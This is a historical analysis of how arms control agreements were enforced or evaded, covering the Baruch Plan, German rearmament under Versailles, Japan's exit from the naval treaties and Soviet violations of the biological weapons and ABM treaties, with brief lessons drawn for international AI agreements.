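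Each side wanted the other to make concessions first. Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspections, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and industry to an international authority under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account hostile to the plan, emphasises that the new authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States".

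The Soviet Union shifted its position on inspection somewhat in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says neither side moved at all. The historian David Holloway describes the evidence, documents from Stalin's files, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. By December Gromyko was willing to let those bodies make routine decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over sanctions. On paper, the Soviet government was therefore more flexible about verification than about enforcement, but nobody found out how much access it would have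 given inspectors.

The commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that ten members supported the American principles, including the ban on vetoes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. He called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. That seems too optimistic, since Gromyko at the same meeting asked for changes "item by item" and for a quick treaty banning the bomb.

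The commission's report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan, including its proposal to remove the veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. Baruch had resigned by then. Secretary of State James Byrnes had never thought abolishing the veto all-important, according to Time's *Atomic Diplomacy*. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

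### Whether removing the veto would have created enforcement

Baruch argued that under the Charter a permanent member that broke the treaty could veto its own punishment. Countries that had given up their bombs, or their chance to build them, would have only that member's word to rely on. In December he added that only would-be violators wanted a veto, a remark that Gromyko called "light-minded". Gromyko argued that the Security Council depended on agreement among the great powers, and that Baruch's clause contradicted the Charter.

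Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates had privately called the clause "unrealistic" from the start. Acheson, who wanted international control and distrusted the Soviet Union, criticized it most thoroughly. On 2 November he explained his views for three hours to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, who recorded them in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson said there was no sheriff who could enforce the law against a state, and no sanction that worked automatically. He said governments could control the opium trade because the violators were individuals, but violators of the atomic agreement would be states, and nobody could expect states to police themselves.

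Acheson then asked who the violator would be. Small countries weren't the problem, and every American had the Soviet Union in mind. He expected that if it broke the treaty, the world would divide almost immediately into two blocs, with Eastern Europe, India and probably China on the Soviet side, and Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America on the American side. He expected war to follow, with or without a treaty. He dismissed the discussion of enforcement as "paper talk" and thought Baruch had made a difficult problem insoluble.

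Acheson seems right about the Soviet Union. A vote to punish it would not have made the war any less terrible or given another country a new reason to fight. Even getting the vote might have been hard. Benjamin Cohen, a State Department official who joined the conversation, said that countries might agree with Baruch and still not want to vote against the Russians on something so important. Acheson doubted that Baruch had ten votes and had heard that the British disagreed with him. Baruch did get ten votes, including Britain's, but the governments were voting for a principle, and none of them had to attack anyone.

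The United States was also in an unusually good position to punish a major power in 1946, because it had atomic bombs and its likely opponent, the Soviet Union, had none. If Hancock doubted even then that Americans would use the bombs against a violator, a threat to use them against a country that could retaliate with its own would be even less believable.

Baruch's argument for removing the veto is stronger when the violator is a smaller country or the punishment is milder. A permanent member can use its veto to protect an ally, as later disputes over North Korea, Iran and Syria showed. A majority vote could also make an embargo lawful and press hesitant countries to join it. Acheson told Ross that a treaty obviously needed an enforcement system, but that the United States shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

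Removing the veto could help deter a small state but still fail to deter a major power. In the previous section's deterrence model, a prize of 100 required a response probability of about 0.81, even with good inspectors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that removing the veto raises the probability of a response from 0.1 to 0.2 for a major power, because most of the reluctance comes from fear of war. That is still far too low to deter. For a small state with a protector on the Council, the same change might raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, which would be enough.

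The clause also made the treaty harder for the Soviet Union to accept. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Soviet officials could reasonably have taken the vote as evidence that they would lose any majority vote on an important question. The rule applied equally to the United States in law, but it is hard to imagine those ten governments voting to punish Washington. Voting rules for an AI agreement present the same difficulty, because a major power that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join.

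### Whether any enforcement clause could have saved the plan

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, is the most hopeful about what Acheson's effort could have achieved. He thinks its success might have prevented the Cold War, and he blames its failure on the growing tension between the former allies. On this view, a plan without Baruch's additions might have had a chance.

Soviet evidence suggests that Stalin was unlikely to accept any agreement that kept him from building a bomb. Holloway notes that Stalin began a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but Holloway doesn't take this as proof that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding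 alternative to Baruch's plan would help. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The Soviet weapons programme started early, so the veto clause probably wasn't what stopped Stalin from agreeing. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gromyko was speaking long afterwards about a decision that wasn't his, and a government can start a weapons programme and later trade it away. The American government was also cautious. According to OSTI, it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces, saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat, and refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

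*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history. It cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the unequal terms as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They also warn that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

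A different enforcement clause could hardly have removed that inequality. During the years of transition, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States to give up its bombs at the end. If the United States had kept them, no other country would have had the weapons to make it comply, with or without a veto. Stalin was already building a bomb, which would give Moscow some protection if the United States broke its promise.

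## Germany and Japan leave the arms limits of the 1920s

The Baruch Plan never took effect, so its penalties were never tested. Major powers did break or leave two earlier agreements. The victors of the First World War imposed the Versailles Treaty on Germany in 1919, limited its armed forces, and sent inspectors to check. Five naval powers negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, with no provision for inspectors. Germany cheated on Versailles for years before openly repudiating its military limits in March 1935. Japan mostly kept to the naval limits and gave lawful notice in December 1934 that it was leaving.

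### What the inspectors found in Germany

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany an army of 100,000 volunteers, with no tanks, military aircraft, poison gas or submarines. Its navy could have six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Germany had to hand over or destroy everything beyond these limits, supervised by three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control for the army, navy and air force. Inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Germany also had to pay for the inspections, which cost about 29 million gold marks.

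*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a UN study of how victors have disarmed defeated states, reports that the military commission, the largest of the three, made 33,381 inspection visits. But the commission started late, because the treaty took almost seven months to enter into force after it was signed. In that time Germany demobilised most of its army without inspectors present, and hundreds of thousands of weapons ended up with civilians. The Allies never got a reliable count of what Germany had at the start, so they could not be sure how much was missing.

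German officers rarely refused an inspection outright. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a history written for the US arms control agency, describes how the German liaison officer would fail to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a factory or barracks an excuse to keep the inspectors out. The inspectors responded by paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped find. At one plant in Saxony, the inspectors discovered 600 hidden gun barrels. *Evading the Treaty*, a newspaper report from March 1925, credits most of the main discoveries to surprise visits.

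The inspection commissions seem to have done well. Burns and Urquidi compared the commissions' findings with studies of German documents captured after the Second World War, and concluded that the commissions missed many details but no significant evasion. They concede that people who violate treaties may not record their violations.

Their verdict is a little generous, because the most ambitious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors' right to visit any point in Germany did not apply. In the early 1920s the German army arranged to work on tanks at Kazan, test poison gas at Saratov and train pilots at Lipetsk. The army wanted somewhere to practise with forbidden weapons, and the Soviet government wanted German technology. The public learned of the arrangement only in December 1926, when German Social Democrats gave the story to the *Manchester Guardian*.

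Germany gained few weapons from its violations. Burns and Urquidi cite figures showing that the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft in 1931, and enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland in March 1933. The violations were more useful for keeping up skills, designs and industrial plans, which would shorten the breakout time if a later government decided to rearm. In January 1930, the head of the British army, General Milne, reported that the German army was no menace to the peace of Europe, but that its leaders were laying the foundations for a large expansion when politics allowed it.

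### Why the Allies stopped enforcing the limits

The commissions could not punish anyone and had to ask the Allied governments to act. At first the governments sometimes did. In March 1921 they occupied three German towns over unpaid reparations, and in May they threatened to occupy the whole Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, unless Germany met their demands on reparations and disarmament. Germany gave in, and by August it had cut its army to 100,000 men and destroyed the heavy weapons the Allies had listed.

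The Allies were already arguing about why Germany was behind schedule in disarming. At San Remo in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers, David Lloyd George and Francesco Nitti, said the German government was sincere but could not control the country. The French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was lying. A sincere government needed more time, and punishing it would be pointless or worse, but more time would only help a dishonest one cheat. The inspectors couldn't settle the question, because the heads of their subcommissions disagreed about it. When France's Marshal Foch proposed in June to accuse Germany of "bad faith", Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

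The French view prevailed in January 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Britain stayed out. The Germans responded with passive resistance and refused to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers, which halted inspections for most of the next two years. The heaviest sanction of the decade therefore also deprived the Allies of much of their information about German weapons, which is a problem for anyone who wants to uphold a treaty by force.

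A milder sanction worked better. The Allies were due to leave the northern part of the occupied Rhineland in January 1925, but they stayed because a new general inspection found that Germany had revived its forbidden General Staff, was training short-term recruits and had not converted several arms factories. They didn't have to invade or persuade their voters to accept a new risk, and Germany had a clear reason to comply. In October the Krupp company began demolishing its large gunmaking plants.

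The Allies then gradually gave up this advantage. In the Locarno agreements of 1925 Germany accepted its western borders, and relations improved so much that Britain in particular was impatient to end inspections. Allied troops had left the northern zone by the end of January 1926, although disputes remained over the General Staff, the police and secret military associations. In December 1926, only days after the *Manchester Guardian* story, the Allies agreed to withdraw the military commission. It closed on 31 January 1927, a day before the two sides compromised over fortifications on Germany's eastern border. *Time* reported that Foch had announced Germany's full compliance, but added, "That is not true." In the magazine's view, Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe, and a great republic could not be held to the letter of the treaty forever.

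The commission's final report went to the League of Nations that July. According to Hansard (1933), the record of debates in the British parliament, it was still in the League's archives six years later. A Belgian senator got parts of it published in November 1933, when Hitler had been in power for most of a year. *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper account from that month, says the report described hidden arms, a militarised police force and military training for young people.

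After 1927 the League's Council could still order an investigation by majority vote. Germany could not veto one, even as a Council member, but the Council never ordered any. Baruch would later treat the veto as the main obstacle to enforcement, but in this case governments had a procedure without a veto and chose not to use it. Foch kept sending complaints to the conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris, some of them petty, such as one about officers attending a ski championship in the demilitarised zone. The British ambassador usually replied that this was now the League's business.

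Several factors made the violations easy to overlook. Enforcement was expensive, as the Ruhr had shown, and the violations looked small. The Allies also had different priorities. France feared the German army, while Britain cared most about the navy and suspected France of using disarmament to cripple Germany. Tanner adds that by 1926 the League's members feared a German alliance with the Soviet Union more than a few illegal weapons, and a harsh response might have pushed the two countries together.

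Many people in Britain also no longer thought the limits were fair. The treaty presented German disarmament as a first step towards limits for every country, but the other countries had not followed. Early in 1932 the British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, described a new German anti-tank gun with a steel carriage and a wooden barrel. The army could turn it into a working gun in a few hours if it had secretly made real barrels. He took this as proof that many of the restrictions were futile. He thought it short-sighted to keep "galling limitations" in force forever, and also warned that there were already signs of the danger to come.

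Berenice Carroll, a historian whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, found no significant increase in the general level of German rearmament after the inspectors left. She thinks several things still restrained Germany, including its laws, its foreign policy, moral support for disarmament and some remaining fear of sanctions. Burns and Urquidi add the cost of weapons during the Depression. This partly supports Chayes and Chayes, since much of the restraint came from inside Germany. But it depended on who governed Germany, and the Allies had prepared no response to a government that didn't care about these restraints.

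The Allies had also withdrawn their last troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. Until then they could punish Germany by refusing to leave, but afterwards they would have to invade.

### From protest to a naval deal in 1935

German rearmament did not speed up much in Hitler's first year. Burns and Urquidi date the real acceleration to 1934 and say the army did not complete its planned expansion until mid-1935. On 9 March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force. A week later Hitler reintroduced conscription and said the army would have 36 divisions, about five times its legal size. The breach was open and the new army was still mostly a plan, so it would have been comparatively easy to stop him then.

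Britain, France and Italy protested. In its note, Britain also asked whether Hitler still wanted to receive the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who went to Berlin the following week. In April the three governments met at Stresa in Italy and declared that they would oppose any one-sided repudiation of treaties that endangered peace, but they did not say how. The League's Council condemned Germany and set up a committee to study economic sanctions, but only for future cases.

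On 18 June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany without getting the consent of France or Italy. Germany could now build a fleet up to 35% of the size of Britain's. It could also have submarines, which Versailles had banned, up to 45% of the British total, and in some circumstances as many as Britain had. Burns and Urquidi say that the agreement in effect ended the naval part of the Versailles Treaty. Britain was one of the states with the right to enforce the limits, and it allowed Germany to break them two months after promising to oppose such violations.

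Britain had reasonable grounds for agreeing. Germany was going to build ships anyway, nobody intended to stop it by force, and a limit of 35% was better than none. If the Versailles treaty no longer had any force, Britain gave up a worthless right and gained a useful promise. Britain also had to think about Japan, which had just announced that it was leaving the Washington treaty.

Britain's naval agreement with Germany helped to break up the Stresa front. It showed France that Britain would settle the naval threat to itself and leave the German army to others, and it taught Hitler that he could break a limit and then negotiate a higher one. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, which set it against its Stresa partners, and in March 1936 German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland. Hitler renounced the naval agreement as well in April 1939.

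In terms of the earlier deterrence model, violations were close to certain to be detected by 1935, but the chance of a serious response had been falling for a decade. Better inspectors probably wouldn't have helped.

### Japan gives two years' notice

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan accepted the lower limit partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which meant a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its own waters. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

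The parties managed without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in a yard that many people can see. Governments told one another when they started and finished a replacement ship, and naval attachés kept watch. Countries could still cheat on details, and several Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, but no country could secretly build an extra fleet.

The ratio caused more resentment than any violation did. Many Japanese officers saw it as a formal declaration that Japan was inferior, and the 1930 treaty provoked such anger that a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. By 1934 Japan was demanding equality with the United States and Britain. Both refused because each had to guard more than one ocean, so equal totals would have given Japan a large advantage in its own region.

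Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended the limits for everyone, but only after two years, so they lasted until the end of 1936. Japan attended another naval conference in London in December 1935 and walked out in January, when the others again rejected its demand for naval equality.

The notice period was still valuable. The United States was well below its treaty allowance in 1934, and Congress had already passed a law that year to build up to it. A ban on starting new battleships ran until the end of 1936, so Japan could not legally begin one while the others waited. The United States laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, and Japan did so in November.

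### Rebuilding as fast as the shipyards could

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty, which limited the size of individual ships and no longer set ratios. Battleships could weigh at most 35,000 tons. The three governments knew Japan might build bigger ones, so they included an "escalator clause". If a country outside the treaty exceeded the limits, any party could exceed them too, as far as its security required. It first had to notify the others and consult them to keep the increase as small as possible.

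The clause was a restorative measure written into the treaty in advance. Nobody had to prove that Japan had done anything wrong, and the three parties could respond to a country outside the treaty without abandoning the limits among themselves.

In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons, the limit in their 1936 naval treaty. Japan refused to say. At the end of March they invoked the treaty's escalator clause, which let them exceed the limit if another country did, and in June they raised it to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, with 18-inch guns. The three countries had guessed correctly that Japan had gone over the limit, but without inspectors they could not tell by how much, so they set the new limit too low to match the *Yamato*.

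The clause gave the United States permission to build larger ships, but the ships themselves took much longer.

| Ship | Construction began | Entered service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *North Carolina* (US battleship, designed for the old limit) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 42 |
| *Yamato* (Japanese battleship) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |
| *Iowa* (US battleship, built to the new limit) | June 1940 | February 1943 | 32 |
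| *Essex* (US aircraft carrier) | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |

The *Iowa*, the first American battleship to use the higher limit, entered service almost five years after the United States invoked the clause. The 1936 treaty also limited battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 if Japan refused to accept the lower limit. Japan refused, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them because a redesign would have delayed the ships.

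Congress voted to expand the navy by about 20% in 1938 and by a further 70% in July 1940. None of the battleships or large aircraft carriers ordered under the 1940 law was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American shipyards later outbuilt Japan's many times over, which more than restored the balance. In the meantime, the expansion may have made war more likely. Japanese naval planners could see from the ships on order that their position would get worse every year after 1941, which gave them a reason to fight soon. Other causes, especially the American oil embargo, mattered at least as much.

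Unlike the governments that met at Stresa, the United States could respond to a treaty partner's departure without anyone else's agreement. The Stresa governments had a legal right to enforce Versailles and, for most of the period, much stronger armies than Germany's, but France would not act without Britain, and Britain preferred a deal. The United States had no right to punish Japan for leaving the naval treaties, but it didn't need one to order more ships. Japan had good reason to expect that it would, just as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants later expected frightened countries to build bombs for their own protection.

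The weakness of rebuilding is the delay. A battleship took longer to build than the two years' notice allowed, but neither side could win a war with one ship, and Japan's yards were slow too. The timing could be much tighter for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A country that started building when it received the notice would, at best, have an empty data centre when its rival could lawfully begin training.

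## Two Soviet violations: biological weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed two arms control treaties that it later broke while claiming to keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons for every member. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, an agreement with the United States alone, limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that a huge radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, and it began taking the radar down the following spring. The Soviet biological weapons programme outlasted the Soviet Union, and British and American inspectors never got into the military laboratories at its centre.

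### A ban without inspectors

Britain's draft of the biological weapons convention included verification and a ban on weapons research. In slides for the University of Maryland's security research centre, CISSM (2013), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, says the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the Soviet government ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

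The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928, and it had just started a more ambitious programme that used genetic engineering. One aim was to make anthrax and plague resistant to several antibiotics at once. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that posed as civilian. Leitenberg lists five main weapons institutes under Biopreparat and about 40 other facilities, including a plant in Kazakhstan with 20,000-litre fermenters. The defence ministry had its own laboratories. About 15% of Biopreparat's work really was civilian, which helped to hide the rest. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had clearance to know that the institute was making weapons, although one of the programme's senior scientists thought the others had almost certainly guessed.

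In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente.

American analysts suspected the laboratory, but much of their evidence consisted of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence, and he was sceptical. Meselson later led a team to the city, and their study, published in *Science* in 1994, settled the cause 15 years after the accident. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip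 running south from the laboratory, in the direction the wind had been blowing.

No government took Sverdlovsk to the Security Council. The Soviet veto made a complaint look pointless, and the United States also had trouble getting people to believe its accusations. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "Yellow Rain", a supposed toxin weapon, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many friendly governments found the evidence so weak that they stopped trusting American claims about violations. Leitenberg says that the Soviet programme never produced the alleged toxins. The false or careless accusation about Yellow Rain therefore made it easier to dismiss the correct one about Sverdlovsk.

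Politicians had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Senator Malcolm Wallop gave some of them in a 1983 article that Reagan's national security adviser passed to the president, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Unless the violator confesses, a politician may doubt that the evidence will convince the public. Someone who has staked a reputation on an agreement doesn't want to announce that it has failed, and a leader who does announce it has to propose a policy to make up for the violation. Wallop opposed most arms control and wanted more weapons, but his last point applied especially to germ weapons, which the United States was not going to rebuild.

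### Two defectors and a private complaint

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British weapons inspector David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that American and British intelligence had been collecting evidence for years, but only Pasechnik's account got the attention of senior policymakers. On 15 May 1990 the two governments complained privately to Soviet officials and said they would rather settle the matter without public discussion.

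On the same day, Lev Zaikov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memo about the programme. The National Security Archive has published a translation. Leitenberg says the memo mixed facts with disinformation, including a claim that the Americans were doing the same thing. Gorbachev told the Americans and British that he would look into the matter, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. Biopreparat helped write the formal reply, and its deputy director, Ken Alibek, delivered it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek defected to the United States in 1992.

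The US and British governments kept quiet about the Soviet germ weapons mainly to protect Gorbachev. By mid-1990 he had lost Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics were declaring independence, and he was turning to the army and the KGB for support. Leitenberg thinks the two governments didn't want to weaken him further, and later felt the same about the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Kelly says germ weapons also had to compete with other issues with Moscow that they had a better chance of resolving. A public scandal would probably also have made it harder to get a new missile treaty through the US Senate.

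Discretion had some benefits. Gorbachev agreed in 1990 to let American and British experts visit Biopreparat, which Kelly says would have been inconceivable earlier. But the two governments gave up the threat of exposure by more or less telling Gorbachev that they wouldn't use it. They waited until early 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, to force a public disclosure. Yeltsin then admitted the violation and in April decreed an end to the programme.

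### The inspectors arrive

The first American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The long negotiations beforehand had given the Soviet hosts time to clean up and rehearse. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said some milling machines were for grinding salt.

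Gorbachev first offered the visits without conditions, but Soviet negotiators soon asked for return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek toured four American sites and found derelict equipment from the programme that the United States had ended in 1969. The team claimed that the Americans had kept their capability in reserve. The claim was far-fetched, but it widened the dispute from Soviet compliance to American compliance as well.

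In September 1992 the three governments signed a joint statement that set up what became known as the trilateral process. Russia acknowledged the past programme and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Access to military sites was supposed to follow. In practice, the inspectors could see four sites per round, and in three of the four cases the two sides disagreed about where a "site" ended. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, suspect organisations shared the grounds with the listed plants. Russian officials would let the inspectors into a neighbouring building only if they gave up another visit.

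Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the inspectors saw test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and large production plants in buildings hardened against attack. Kelly says the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British about those sites. The visits also led to some dismantling at Obolensk. But the two rounds covered only seven sites in Russia, none of them military.

The return visits caused more trouble in the United States than in Russia. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians to two of its sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. A British vaccine company handled a similar visit comfortably, with help from government advisers. Kelly thinks the American industry's anger contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement on verifying the convention.

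By 1994 the talks were mostly about procedure. Russian negotiators wanted to limit visits to two days and to agree on definitions before anyone entered a military site. David Franz, an American participant interviewed by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), remembered haggling over how many laboratories each side could see and what the hosts could cover up. He thought the Americans had tried too hard to extract a confession, and that scientists working together on a shared problem would have achieved more. Such work might have improved the mood at Biopreparat, but it is less clear why it would have opened the military laboratories. The process ended with an April 1996 letter from Russia that the Americans didn't answer.

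Russia took the same approach to the wider talks on verification. Ward (2004) reports that Russia demanded work on "definitions of terms and objective criteria" in return for supporting the negotiations. Those talks ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that the convention still needs declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

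### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty let each country build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can warn of incoming missiles, but one deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors against them as part of a nationwide defence, which the treaty banned. The rule was a way of lengthening breakout time. According to the American record of a September 1988 meeting, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that such radars took so long to build that the other side could spot them before they were finished.

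An American satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when it had probably been under construction for two years or more. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced out across Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) judged that it was for early warning, partly because its antennas sloped at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet warning radars. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences sloped at 25 degrees. The Reagan administration often described Krasnoyarsk as something more sinister, but even an early-warning radar was illegal at that location.

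The Soviet military had apparently put the radar at Krasnoyarsk to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who say that the defence minister and the General Staff wanted to cover a gap in the north-east. A legal site near the Arctic city of Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so they chose Krasnoyarsk and prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two experts write that nobody imagined how much political trouble this would cause.

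The discovery became public almost at once. By 5 August 1983, *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had criticised the administration for its silence. In the following years, Reagan reported the violation to Congress six times, and the Soviet government kept denying it.

In September 1987 three Democratic congressmen and their advisers became the first Westerners to visit the site. In about four hours there, they took roughly 1,000 photographs. They found shoddy concrete, no protection against a nuclear blast, and a building at least two years from completion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The State Department reasonably did not change its position. The visitors had learned how well the radar would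 work, but the main legal question was where it stood and which way it faced, and satellite images had shown both four years earlier.

### What Moscow offered, and what Washington refused

The Soviet government tried repeatedly to get something in return for the radar. Its terms became steadily more generous.

| Date | Soviet offer | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| By November 1987 | Mothball the radar | The United States mothballs its new radars in Greenland and Britain |
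| July 1988 | Dismantle it, with verification | The United States keeps to the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
| September 1988 | Turn it into an international space research centre | Nothing equivalent from the United States |
| September 1989 | Dismantle it | Nothing |

Soviet leaders had privately considered the July 1988 offer months earlier. In a November 1987 memo, published by the National Security Archive as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, called the offer a "measure of last resort".

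The American position hardly moved. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, issued after a review of the treaty in August 1988, said the radar made it "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on long-range missiles or missile defence. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which could have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty. Nitze and Timbie wrote in a memo to Shultz, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, that both antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, and that halting construction would not be enough. They wanted to ensure that if the Soviet government changed its mind, building a radar there would take as long as it would have in 1972.

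The Soviet complaint about the American radars was stronger than Washington admitted. The radars were in Greenland and Britain, which are not on the periphery of the United States. Shultz argued that the treaty allowed each side to modernise radars it already had there. Karpov replied that the old radars were a different, less powerful type. When Shevardnadze suggested that Soviet experts visit the Greenland site to settle the matter, Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say".

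In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that he would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, which doesn't quite fit with the memo he had signed two years earlier. Demolition began in May 1990. In July 1991 the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut their long-range nuclear weapons.

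### Why only one violation ended

Unlike the biological weapons programme, the radar was visible to anyone with a satellite. By April 1987 a Swedish company was selling pictures of it. Once people knew where it was, the only plausible conclusion was that it broke the treaty, and satellite images could later confirm its demolition. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, so even inspectors standing next to one could not prove what it was for. Kelly says that the visits to Russia never produced a "smoking gun". An AI data centre resembles both cases, because the building is visible by satellite but the model being trained inside it is not.

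But the radar's visibility can't explain why the Soviet government waited until 1989 to give it up, since it was just as visible in 1983. Good evidence didn't end the biological programme either. After Pasechnik defected, the Americans and British knew a great deal about Biopreparat, and Gorbachev still lied to them.

Military value is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The radar was easy to give up because it was unfinished and might have added little to Soviet defences. Robert Gates of the CIA pointed out in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that a defence that depended on a few such targets might not be worth having. The germ weapons may not have been worth much either. Leitenberg found large research and production capacity but weak means of delivery, with cluster bombs and spray tanks for aircraft but no long-range missile. He could not establish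 whom the military planned to use the weapons against. Over the same years the Soviet military gave up 40,000 tanks by treaty, so it could be made to surrender things it valued. Unlike the radar, the biological programme had dozens of institutes with managers, budgets and secrets to protect.

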